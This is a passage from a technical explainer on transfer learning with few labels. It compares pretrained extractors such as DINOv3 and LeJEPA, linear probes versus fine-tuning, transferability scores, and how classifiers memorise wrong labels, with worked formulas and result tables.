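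Part of the robust networks' advantage may come from how Salman and colleagues trained their probes. Kornblith and colleagues got 60.3% on cars and 74.6% on food with an ordinary ResNet-50, while Salman and colleagues report only 51.4% and 69.3% for their robust networks. The set-ups differ in other ways too, so this is not a direct test. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust networks scored higher than even Kornblith and colleagues' ResNet-50, which reached 92.4% and 76.9%. Robust features therefore look like a good choice for small or blurry images, but their advantage on other images is unproven.

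### How a network learns features without labels

Class collapse comes from labels that treat different images as the same. Self-supervised training has no such labels. SimCLR, the method that Rosenfeld and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, is among the simplest:

1. Take a batch of $N$ images and make two altered views of each, for example by cropping at random and changing the colours. This gives $2N$ views.
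2. Run each view through the encoder to get its features $h$.
3. Run $h$ through a small second network, the projector, to get a shorter list $z$.
4. For each view, compute a loss that is low when its $z$ is close to that of its partner (the other view of the same image) and far from all the rest.
5. Adjust the weights of both networks to lower the average loss, then repeat with a new batch.

For view $i$ with partner $j$, the loss in step 4 is

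$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all $2N-1$ other views, including the partner. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking out the partner among them. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar views dominate the sum.

In a batch of two images, each view has one partner and two unrelated views. With $\tau = 0.2$, if the similarity to the partner is 0.9 and to each unrelated view 0.1, the fraction is $e^{4.5}/(e^{4.5} + 2e^{0.5}) \approx 0.96$, and the loss is about 0.04. If all three similarities are 0.9, the fraction is one third and the loss is about 1.1. The method needs unrelated views to penalize this second case. Without them, the network could minimize the loss by giving every image the same features.

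After training, the user discards the projector and keeps the encoder. Its features tend to hold information that the two views share and that distinguishes one photograph from another. Two pictures of different dogs count as unrelated, so the loss does not reward the network for giving them identical features. But the features may lose information about anything the alterations change. If training always varies the colours, the features may be poor for telling apart birds that differ mainly in colour.

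The loss works best with many unrelated views, which SimCLR gets from very large batches and later methods get by storing them. *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives* (Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues, 2026) keeps 4,096 lists from earlier batches and creates extra ones that are deliberately hard to tell from the partner. It also includes ImageNet probe results for other methods. For a transformer with 86 million weights, training on ImageNet with labels gives 81.8%, the paper's own method 77.1%, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, 68.0%. The labelled network has an advantage because the test uses the same classes it trained on.

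MAE's low score doesn't mean that it learned little. Kaltampanidis, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2025) point out in *Which Direction to Choose?*, their study of frozen features, that networks of this kind usually need fine-tuning to do well. They also found that a linear classifier generally worked better than cosine similarity, which many applications use to compare features.

### Self-supervised, supervised and image-text networks

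DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, trains one network, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher, on different views of the same image. It uses no labels and no unrelated views. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The largest version has 7 billion weights. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a test of image networks on ultrasound scans, DINOv3's training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts.

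Its main rivals are image-text networks, which learn to match images with their captions. This is similar to SimCLR's task, with the caption in place of the second view. Captions are a loose kind of label, since people usually name what they photograph. The Perception Encoder of Bolya and colleagues and Google's SigLIP 2 both trained on more than 40 billion image-caption pairs. Siméoni and colleagues report these accuracies for linear probes on frozen features:

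| Target data set | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | Perception Encoder | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| Average of 12 smaller sets | 93.0% | 92.6% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Places205 (scenes) | 70.0% | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| iNaturalist 2018 (species) | 85.6% | 80.7% | 86.6% | 80.7% |
| iNaturalist 2021 (species) | 89.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| ObjectNet (objects in odd positions) | 79.0% | 66.4% | 80.2% | 78.6% |

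For ObjectNet, the researchers trained the probe on ImageNet and tested it on the new photographs. The Perception Encoder scores highest in every row but one, but it never leads DINOv3 by more than 1.5 points, and DINOv3 leads by 2.8 points on the larger species collection. DINOv3's developers reported these figures and had good reason to show it at its best, so the rows where it loses are more convincing.

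Networks trained on class labels also remain competitive when the training set is large enough. A network with 22 billion weights, trained on billions of labelled images that only Google can use, reached 89.5% on ImageNet and 94.3% on drawings, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. DINOv3 scored 91.1% on the renditions under a slightly different protocol.

DINOv3 is clearly better at tasks that depend on where things are in an image or on recognising one particular object. When a linear probe classified each small patch of a scene, DINOv3 scored 55.9 on mean intersection over union and the Perception Encoder scored 38.9. This advantage doesn't help a user who needs only one label per photograph. Any of these networks should do well at telling dogs from fish, and the choice between them matters less there than it does for telling bird species apart.

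Few people with a small labelled set will want to run DINOv3's largest network, which has 7 billion weights. Meta also offers smaller networks trained to reproduce its output, including versions with 86 million and 307 million weights. *CanViT* (2026) includes new ImageNet probes for the five smaller transformers, and all five matched or beat the best accuracy that DINOv3's makers report on a relabelled version of the test set. Newer methods have so far focused on location tasks. In a comparison between small networks, *CODI* (2026) improves on DINOv3's training technique by 2.9 points in segmentation, but adding its loss to an already trained network did not improve classification.

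### Pretraining on the target's own images

All these networks were trained mostly on everyday photographs. For telescope images or tissue slides, a small network trained on unlabelled images from the same field might work better. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) makes the strongest case for this *in-domain pretraining*.

Their method also makes the features of different views of an image predict one another. To prevent the trivial solution in which all images have the same features, it adds a penalty that pushes the features towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has the same spread in every direction. They prove that, for a fixed total spread, spreading the features evenly across directions minimises the variance of a least-squares probe's weights. If features vary a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, small chance differences in the training sample can greatly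 change the probe's weight in the second direction.

Their main test uses Galaxy10, which has 11,008 training images of galaxies in ten classes. They trained small networks on these images without labels, then compared probes fitted on those networks with probes fitted on small versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3.

| Labelled images per class | LeJEPA, trained on galaxies | DINOv3 (small) | DINOv2 (small) |
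|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.1% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| 10 | 60.6% | 51.5% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 74.8% | 65.9% | 62.5% |
| All | 78.2% | 71.4% | 67.6% |

The LeJEPA network in the table is a ResNet-34 with 21 million weights. With ten labels per class, in-domain pretraining gains nine percentage points, as much as a user might hope to gain from several times more labels. After fine-tuning on all the labels, the lead shrinks to 1.7 points (83.3% against 81.6%).

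Balestriero and LeCun conclude that in-domain training beats generic transfer, but their results support this only for galaxies. They also trained small networks on five sets of ordinary photographs and compared them with a general self-supervised network of 630 million weights. The general network scored higher on all five, including 86.9% against 70.4% on CIFAR-100 and 81.1% against 78.4% on food. On galaxies it scored only 62.9%. The table above compares LeJEPA with the smallest DINOv3 transformer, not the 7-billion-weight network, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap a larger general model would close.

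Oxford Flowers, one of the five photograph sets, has only 1,020 training images, fewer than Dogfish's 1,800. The best LeJEPA network trained on it reached 82.2%, an impressive result for 102 classes and no outside data. This suggests that 1,800 images may be enough for self-supervised training, although Rosenfeld and colleagues assumed in 2020 that they were too few. But the general network reached 85.8%, and in other experiments with twice as many labelled flowers, a probe on ordinary ImageNet features reached 94%. For Dogfish, the main reason to train an extractor on the target images would be not trusting any available supplier of pretrained extractors.

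Large models are also trained on specialised data. Siméoni and colleagues trained a separate version of DINOv3 on satellite images and report that it beat earlier approaches on such images. *HERO* (2026) applies DINOv3's training technique to microscope images of tissue. That training took about ten days on 32 high-end graphics processors, far more computing power than most people with a small labelled set have, but they can download the resulting model. So the best choice for a specialised field is often a large network already trained on data from that field.

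### When pretraining barely helps: time series

Images are a favourable case for transfer, because edges, textures and shapes recur in almost every kind of photograph. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, tested seven self-supervised methods on time series such as sensor readings and gesture recordings. They gave every method the same eight-layer transformer and pretrained it on about 680,000 series from many fields. For classification, they tested each method on nine target data sets.

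A probe on pretrained features beat a probe on features from an untrained network with random weights in only 29 of the 63 combinations. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 42. The gains were concentrated in a few tasks, including handwriting and spoken digits, and no method helped on some other data sets. Pretraining on artificial series gave better frozen features than pretraining on the same number of real series in 37 of the 63 combinations.

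Major and colleagues also found some support for in-domain pretraining, but they tested it only for forecasting, where it beat pretraining on the mixed collection in 34 of 49 comparisons, lost 11 and tied 4. LeJEPA's developers present it as working without special adjustments, but it often gave different series nearly identical features until the researchers changed how it altered the series. After that change, it gave the best frozen features on five of the nine classification sets but the best fine-tuned network on only two, so the extractor that does best with a linear probe may not be the best one to fine-tune.

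### Scoring extractors without training a classifier

When there are hundreds of candidate networks, fine-tuning each one takes too long, and even fitting a probe to each may. Researchers have therefore proposed *transferability scores*, which use a single pass over the target images to estimate how well a network will transfer. LEEP (log expected empirical prediction) is one of the simplest. It measures how well the network's original classes predict the new labels, so the network must still have its original last layer.

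Let $p_s(x)$ be the probability that the network assigns to source class $s$ for image $x$, and let the target set have $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. First compute how often each target label $y$ goes with each source class:

$$\hat P(y, s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} p_s(x_i), \qquad \hat P(y \mid s) = \frac{\hat P(y,s)}{\sum_{y'} \hat P(y', s)} .$$

Then predict each image's label from its source-class probabilities, and average the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

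$$\text{LEEP} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{s} \hat P(y_i \mid s)\, p_s(x_i) .$$

The highest possible LEEP score is 0. Suppose a network has only two source classes, wolf and shark, and the target set has equally many dogs and fish. If the network assigns every dog a 90% probability of being a wolf and every fish a 90% probability of being a shark, then $\hat P(\text{dog} \mid \text{wolf}) = 0.9$. The correct label of each image gets a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, and the score is $\log 0.82 \approx -0.20$. If the network instead assigns both dogs and fish a 90% probability of being a wolf, its outputs don't distinguish them, so each label gets a probability of 0.5 and the score is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. LEEP thus quantifies the check for merged classes from the end of the previous section.

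LEEP uses only the network's final output, which contains much less information than the features below it. Kornblith and colleagues tried a cruder version of the same idea on the pets data, where most breeds are ImageNet classes. Translating each ImageNet prediction directly into a breed gave 71.2% accuracy, against about 92% for a probe on the features. Direct translation did much worse on their other data sets. LEEP loses less information because it uses all the probabilities instead of only the top one, but it can still underrate a network whose features separate classes that its output confuses. It also can't score self-supervised networks such as DINOv3.

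Balestriero and LeCun report that LeJEPA's self-supervised training loss has a rank correlation of about 85% with later probe accuracy. The loss therefore helps someone training several LeJEPA networks pick the best one without labels. Training loss can't be used to rank extractors from different sources, because their losses measure different things.

Someone with 1,800 images hardly needs a score such as LEEP. Computing the features takes minutes, and fitting a logistic regression to them takes seconds. This probe directly measures what LEEP estimates, so a score is useful mainly for shortening a very long list of candidate extractors.

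### An order of steps

For a small labelled set like Dogfish, the evidence suggests this procedure:

1. Put the test images aside and leave them untouched until the last step. Note any extractor that has already trained on labelled examples of the target classes.
2. Draw up a list of four or five extractors of different kinds: a self-supervised network such as one of the smaller DINOv3 models, an image-text network, a network trained on labels with the standard loss, and any network trained on images from the same field. For small or blurry images, add an adversarially trained one. Include an untrained network as a baseline. Leave out any network whose supplier seems doubtful, since good accuracy does not rule out tampering.
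3. Compute the features of all training images once per extractor and save them.
4. Fit a regularised logistic regression to each set of features and compare them by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the probe to part of the training set and tests it on the rest. At 95% accuracy on 1,800 images, chance alone typically moves the result by about half a point. Treat smaller differences as ties, and prefer the smaller or better documented network.
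5. If the best extractor hardly beats the untrained one, or the images look nothing like photographs, consider in-domain pretraining. It is most promising with ten thousand or more unlabelled images.
6. If the plan is to fine-tune, fine-tune the best two or three before choosing, because the order may change.
7. Measure the chosen extractor and classifier once on the test images.

Steps 4 and 6 use the target labels to choose the features, which is harmless only if those labels are clean.

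## Fitting a classifier on few labels

Once the extractor is fixed, training on the target labels fits only the classifier's few thousand weights instead of the network's millions. Theoretical results confirm that this reduces the number of labels needed, provided the source tasks were varied enough.

### Why good features reduce the labels needed

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, calculate the saving in a simple model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. A much shorter list of $k$ features, each a weighted sum of the inputs, is enough to predict the answer in every task:

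$$y = w_t \cdot (B^\top x) + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $B$ computes the features and is the same for all tasks, while task $t$ has its own $k$ weights $w_t$. The learner estimates $B$ from $T$ source tasks with $n_1$ examples each, freezes it, and fits $k$ new weights to the $n_2$ examples of the target task. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Du and colleagues prove that the expected error, on top of the unavoidable noise, is at most

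$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{dk}{c\,n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $c$ measures how well the source inputs cover the target inputs. The first term comes from errors in the features and falls as the total amount of source data grows. The second comes from errors in the classifier, which has $k$ weights to learn from $n_2$ labels. Learning the target task alone requires fitting $d$ weights and gives an error of about $\sigma^2 d/n_2$.

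With 10,000 inputs, 100 features, $c = 1$, 200 source tasks of 50,000 examples each and 1,000 target labels, each term is 0.1, so the total is $0.2\,\sigma^2$. Without the source tasks, the same total would require 50,000 target labels. More target labels reduce only the second term, so the error can't fall below $0.1\,\sigma^2$ without better features.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, study the same kind of linear model and add lower bounds on the number of examples needed to learn the features. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the two-part bound to nonlinear extractors and other classifiers. In the same notation, their bound is roughly

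$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal H) + T\,C(\mathcal F)}{n_1 T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal F)}{n_2}},$$

where $C(\mathcal H)$ measures the complexity of the possible extractors and $C(\mathcal F)$ that of the possible classifiers. With plentiful source data, the number of target labels needed depends only on $C(\mathcal F)$.

The factor $\nu$ measures the diversity of the source tasks, and both theories depend on it. Du and colleagues require the source weights $w_1, \dots, w_T$ to cover all $k$ directions of the feature space about equally. They also require the source inputs to vary in every direction that the target inputs do. In the earlier fox and wolf example, more photographs of cats and lorries would not have added the direction the network lacked. A single data set with many classes can meet the diversity requirement, because each ImageNet class can count as a separate task of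 deciding whether an image belongs to it.

The first bound assumes many more target labels than features, but Dogfish has fewer labels than features. For such cases, Du and colleagues give another version that limits the size of the weights instead of their number. In this version, the classifier's part of the error depends on the variance of the inputs along their most variable direction. When learning the target task alone, the error depends on the variance summed over all directions, which can be far larger. A probe with more weights than examples can therefore still learn if its weights are kept small.

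### Ridge regression as a weighted sum of labels

*Ridge regression* keeps the weights small by adding a penalty to least squares. Let $X$ hold the features of the $n$ training images, one image per row, and let $y$ hold their labels, 0 or 1. The method picks the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\lVert X\beta - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert^2 ,$$

where a larger $\lambda$ gives smaller weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(X^\top X + \lambda I)\beta = X^\top y$. The score of a new image $x$ is therefore

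$$h(x)\cdot\beta = h(x)^\top (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i y_i, \qquad \alpha = X(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}h(x).$$

Rosenfeld and colleagues fit their classifiers this way and predict class 1 when the score is at least $1/2$.

The least-squares score is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights $\alpha_i$ that depend on the images and on $\lambda$ but not on the labels. Changing label $i$ from 1 to 0 therefore lowers the score by exactly $\alpha_i$. Logistic regression has no such formula, so Rosenfeld and colleagues build their certificates on least squares.

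For a small example, suppose there are ten training images of dogs with features $(1,0)$ and label 1, and ten of fish with features $(0,1)$ and label 0. With $\lambda = 1$,

$$X^\top X + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} 11 & 0\\ 0 & 11\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a new dog at $(1,0)$, each training dog's label gets weight $1/11$ and each training fish's label gets weight 0, so the score is $10/11$. Flipping four dog labels lowers the score to $6/11$, which is still above $1/2$. Flipping a fifth lowers it to $5/11$, and the prediction changes to fish. With only two training images per class, each dog's label has weight $1/3$ and the score is $2/3$. A single flip then lowers the score to $1/3$ and changes the prediction.

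The prediction for a new fish at $(0,1)$ is slightly more robust. Its score starts at 0, and each flipped fish label adds $1/11$, so it takes six flips to change the prediction. This imbalance arises because the penalty pulls every score towards 0, which is on the fish side of the threshold. A larger penalty increases the imbalance. With $\lambda = 9$, the dog's score is $10/19$, and one flipped dog label is enough to change its prediction. Coding the labels as $-1$ and $+1$, with a threshold of 0, removes the imbalance.

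The weights are independent of the labels only if $\lambda$ is too. Cross-validation uses the labels to choose $\lambda$, and so does the formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues use, which includes an estimate of the label noise. With either method, a flipped label can also change $\lambda$ and therefore every weight.

### Neighbours, class means and probes

*Nearest-neighbour* classification finds the $m$ training images whose features are closest to those of the new image and takes a majority vote of their labels. This is also a weighted sum of labels, with weight $1/m$ for each neighbour and 0 for the rest. With $m = 1$, a single wrong label can change the prediction. The method also works on tabular data. In *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026), it performed significantly better on a language model's features of each row than on the raw table.

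*Nearest class mean* averages the features of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the closest average. It can work with one example per class because it has no weights to fit. *RepICL* (2026) describes two common variants. One scales every feature vector to the same length. The other also subtracts the average of the labelled examples before scaling, and compares by cosine similarity.

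Averaging can also protect against flipped labels. In the example with ten dogs and ten fish, nearest class mean still classifies the new dog correctly after any nine flips. When some dogs are labeled "fish", the average of the remaining dogs is still exactly $(1,0)$. Real classes are spread out, so an attacker can shift an average by choosing which labels to flip, and the advantage will be smaller.

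Unlike nearest class mean, a linear probe can weight some features more than others, but it needs labels to learn which ones matter. *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) lies between the two. It compares class averages after scaling down the directions in which images of the same class vary most. With few labels, it can't estimate this variation reliably, so the *shrinkage* version moves the estimate towards equal variation in all directions.

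*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) compared these classifiers on features from three text models, with two to ten labels per class and ten random draws of the training examples. The table gives accuracy with five labels per class on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions sorted into 77 classes.

| Text model | Number of features | Linear probe | Nearest class mean | Shrinkage LDA |
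|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 384 | 79.7% | 76.8% | 77.1% |
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 85.4% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 72.0% | 60.2% | 76.0% |

The choice of text model matters more here than the choice of classifier, and the best classifier depends on the model. Shrinkage LDA beat the probe in all 16 settings with E5-Mistral, the only one of the three built from a text-generating language model, but lost to nearest class mean in all 16 with BGE-large. E5-Mistral's large number of features doesn't explain shrinkage LDA's advantage over the probe. When Qu reduced the features to 1,024, shrinkage LDA still scored 75.4% and the probe 71.9%.

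E5-Mistral's features lag behind BGE-large's mainly when labels are few. With a linear probe on Banking77, the gap was 21.7 points at two labels per class and 4.0 points at 30. A small trial can therefore make an extractor look worse than it would with the full training set.

For simpler questions about a language model's internal features, about a hundred labels per class may be enough. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes on roughly 100 examples per class to study persuasion in conversations, and the probes did at least as well as prompting a language model. More elaborate features have not reduced the number of labels needed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's features as a longer list of mostly zeros. Adding these features to the ordinary options did not improve results on average across training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples.

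### How fine-tuning distorts good features

Fine-tuning can adapt the features to the target task, but it can also damage them. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use two-layer linear networks to explain the damage.

Suppose each input has two numbers and the correct answer is their sum. The pretrained network computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with the correct weights, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$. The last layer multiplies this feature by a weight $v$. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0. A linear probe trains only $v$, learns $v = 1$, and is correct for all inputs.

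Fine-tuning trains $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together, but $b_2$ doesn't change because $x_2$ is 0 in every training example. If $v$ starts at 0, then $v$ and $b_1$ both grow until their product is 1, at about $v = 0.79$ and $b_1 = 1.27$. The network then fits the training data perfectly, but it outputs 0.79 instead of 1 for the input $(0,1)$, because the last layer has adjusted to a feature that changed for some inputs and not for others.

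The remedy is to fit the linear layer first and then fine-tune. In the example, $v$ then starts at 1, where the training error is already zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Real features are imperfect, so fine-tuning still changes them, but less. In one of the animal data sets that Kumar and colleagues used, the features moved about one-twentieth as much as they did when fine-tuning started from a random last layer.

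They compared the three methods on six data sets and on ten test sets that differed from the training data. For example, one classifier was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

| Method | Average accuracy, same kind of data | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

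Plain fine-tuning beat the probe on only two of the ten shifted test sets, and those two closely resemble the training data. Fine-tuning trailed the probe even when Kumar and colleagues stopped training early and used the shifted test data to pick the best stopping point and learning rate. It reached 61.3% accuracy, and the probe reached 67.1%. Fine-tuning can still be the better choice for shifted data when the original features are poor.

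These training sets had at least 20,000 images. With far fewer images, the training examples cover so few directions that even ordinary test images may lie partly outside them. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments by Kornblith, Shlens and Le in which the probe could outperform fine-tuning when there were very few examples, but fine-tuning did better on all 11 data sets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

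### Frozen features or fine-tuning with few images

Newer results are more favourable to fine-tuning. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the image encoder of CLIP, an image-text network, on 600 small tasks from each of ten data sets, with 2 to 15 classes in most tasks and at most ten training images per class. Averaged over the ten data sets, a linear probe reached 77.2% and fine-tuning the whole encoder reached 81.0%.

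| Data set | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 95.5% | 95.9% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 72.1% | 73.1% |
| Satellite images | 81.5% | 87.6% |
| Quick Draw (doodles) | 70.8% | 78.9% |
| Plant diseases | 75.3% | 83.7% |

Fine-tuning gained almost nothing on flowers and about eight points on doodles and plant diseases. Liu and colleagues found that the gain varied with the task in the same way. Telling dogs from fish in ordinary photographs is closer to the flower task than to the other two.

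Part of fine-tuning's advantage may come from averaging. Luo and colleagues train a copy of the classifier with each of many combinations of learning rate and training length, then average the copies' predictions. Averaging usually helps most when the copies make different mistakes, and fine-tuned networks probably differ from one another more than probes on the same features do. Fine-tuning a single network may therefore bring a smaller gain.

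Changing only a small part of the network works about as well. *LoRA*, a common method of this kind, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It scored 81.2% in the same test, and the best other partial method scored 82.3%. The choice of pretrained network mattered more. With full fine-tuning, averages ranged from 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 to 85.3% for a mid-sized DINOv2.

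*Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a similar advantage for LoRA on another image-text network. With three images per class, LoRA reached 91.9%, compared with 91.05% for a method based on class prototypes and 87.45% for a linear probe. With 20 images per class, LoRA reached 95.25%. Heavily altering the training images at random helped LoRA but hurt the probe, so the two methods need different training settings.

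Qu found that fine-tuning's advantage on text can shrink as labels are added. SetFit fine-tunes a text model on pairs of labelled examples, bringing texts of the same class closer together. With two labels per class, it beat the probe on Banking77 and on a 150-class dataset, but it fell behind with more labels. On two datasets with few classes, putting the labelled examples into a language model's prompt, with no training, clearly beat both SetFit and LoRA at two or three labels per class. By ten labels per class, at least one of the fine-tuned methods had caught up on each dataset.

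Probes are still much faster to train. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an image-text network with LoRA takes up to two hours per data set, compared with seconds for methods that reuse saved features. Speed matters when repeating an experiment on many random splits or testing how much a few wrong labels change the result.

### Data size and feature overlap

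Pretraining can also give worse results than training from scratch. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024) calculate when this happens in networks made only of linear layers. In both the source and target tasks, the correct output is a weighted sum of the $d$ inputs, with weights given by the unit vectors $\beta_s$ and $\beta_t$ respectively. The overlap between the tasks is $\cos\theta = \beta_s\cdot\beta_t$, which is 1 for identical tasks and 0 for unrelated ones.

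The source data are unlimited, and the network starts training from very small weights. Tahir and colleagues prove that its features then keep only the direction $\beta_s$ and lose all the others. A probe on these frozen features can never learn the part of the target that lies outside that direction, however many labels it gets. With $n$ target examples, no label noise and $n < d$, the errors in large networks are

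$$E_{\text{scratch}} = 1 - \frac{n}{d}, \qquad E_{\text{frozen}} = \sin^2\theta, \qquad E_{\text{fine-tuned}} = 2\left(1 - \frac{n}{d}\right)(1 - \cos\theta).$$

A model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 inputs and an overlap of 0.8.

| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
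| 500 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 800 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Frozen features beat training from scratch as long as $n/d < \cos^2\theta$, which here means up to 640 examples. Fine-tuning beats training from scratch when the overlap $\cos\theta$ is above $1/2$ and $n < d$, but does worse when the overlap is below $1/2$. Comparing the formulas for the two methods shows that frozen features beat fine-tuning only while $n/d < (1-\cos\theta)/2$, or up to 100 examples here.

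Label noise affects frozen features less than it affects fine-tuning or training from scratch. With 500 examples and noise of variance 0.25, the errors of the fine-tuned network and the one trained from scratch both rise by 0.25, to 0.45 and 0.75. The error with frozen features rises by only about 0.001, because the probe can fit the noise in only one direction. Freezing now has the lowest error of the three, which is one reason to prefer a probe when some labels may be wrong.

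Real extractors learn from many classes and keep many directions, so a probe on them should have a much smaller unavoidable error than in this model. Tahir and colleagues also found the general pattern in simulations of two-layer nonlinear networks, where they controlled what fraction of the features needed for the target was missing from the source. When more features were missing, training from scratch overtook the probe with fewer target examples. They also found that a source network trained to specialise less could do at least as well as training from scratch.

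### Checking the result

When labels are few, the choice of labelled examples can change which method looks best. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small DINOv2 network on one labelled satellite image per class. Accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80% depending on which images they drew. Comparisons between classifiers should therefore be repeated on several random splits of the labelled data, using the same splits for every method.

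A held-out test set has to be large enough to show the differences that matter. With the 600 test images in Koh and Liang's version of Dogfish, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. With 20, it would be about five points. Splitting the training data differently shows how much the result depends on the training examples, but it doesn't reduce the error from having few test images.

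Tuning can matter more than the choice of classifier. When Qu used the default penalty for the linear probe instead of choosing it by cross-validation, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower in every setting. LoRA scored more than 20 points lower with default settings than with settings chosen by a small search. Luo and colleagues object that many published methods were tuned on large validation sets, which someone with few labels does not have.

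Cross-validation on the 1,800 Dogfish labels avoids this problem, but Luo and colleagues found it unreliable with only a few labels per class, and it is impossible with one. In those cases, averaging predictions over several settings is safer. In one test with a single label per class, individual settings had accuracies from 42% to 71%, and averaging their predictions gave 70.7%. If labels may be wrong, the held-out labels used for validation may be wrong too, so the user should check them by hand.

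A baseline with random features helps show how much of a classifier's score comes from the pretrained features. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) replaced the features of a very small image set with random numbers and measured AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Logistic regression on the random numbers scored 0.474, close to guessing, but a flexible classifier based on decision trees scored 0.689. An AUC of 0.7 from that classifier on such a small data set would therefore be little evidence that the real features are useful.

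The user should also train a small network from scratch on the same labels and tune it just as carefully. In the model of Tahir and colleagues, an unregularised network trained from scratch does so badly when $n$ is close to $d$ that even features from a completely unrelated task beat it. In their simulations, this apparent benefit of pretraining disappeared once they regularised that network.

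## Learning features with or without labels that may be wrong

If some of the 1,800 Dogfish labels may be wrong, the user has to decide how much of the network those labels should influence. Labels indicate which differences between images matter, such as the colours of birds, which SimCLR's features may lose. But a network with enough weights can also memorize wrong labels. Features learned without labels avoid this problem, but they may lack information the task needs, and learning good ones from the target's own images takes many images. Frozen features from another source also avoid it, but a classifier trained on them can still learn the errors. Most experiments on this choice use random errors, not label flips chosen by an attacker.

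### How networks memorise wrong labels

A network has *memorised* a wrong label when it predicts that label, instead of the true class, for the training image that carries it. This tends to happen late in training. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. The network at first put many of the mislabelled images in their true classes, but later switched to the wrong labels. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), earlier work showed that standard networks can fit a whole data set of random labels, and Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns from correctly labelled examples before they fit the wrong labels.

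Liu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases, so the problem also concerns a probe on frozen features. The reason lies in how gradient descent weighs the examples. Let $y_i$ be 1 for the label "dog" and 0 for "fish", and let $p_i$ be the probability of "dog" that the classifier currently gives image $i$. Each training step changes the weights by an amount proportional to

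$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, h(x_i).$$

Each image pulls the weights along its own features, and it pulls harder the further the prediction is from its label.

Suppose that 80 of 100 dogs have the right label and 20 have the label "fish". At the start every $p_i$ is 0.5, so each image pulls with a strength of 0.5. On the features that all dogs share, the correct labels pull towards "dog" with a total strength of 40, and the wrong ones pull towards "fish" with a total strength of 10. The classifier therefore learns to recognise dogs, including the mislabelled ones. Once it gives every dog image a probability of 0.8 of being a dog, the pulls cancel out, because $80 \times 0.2 = 16$ and $20 \times 0.8 = 16$.

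If the classifier had only the shared features, training would stop there with every dog classified correctly. But each photograph also has its own features, such as an unusual background. Each mislabelled dog now influences training four times as strongly as each correctly labelled one, and the classifier can fit the wrong label by putting weight on that photograph's own features. Liu and colleagues prove that when there are almost as many features as examples, training eventually fits every wrong label.

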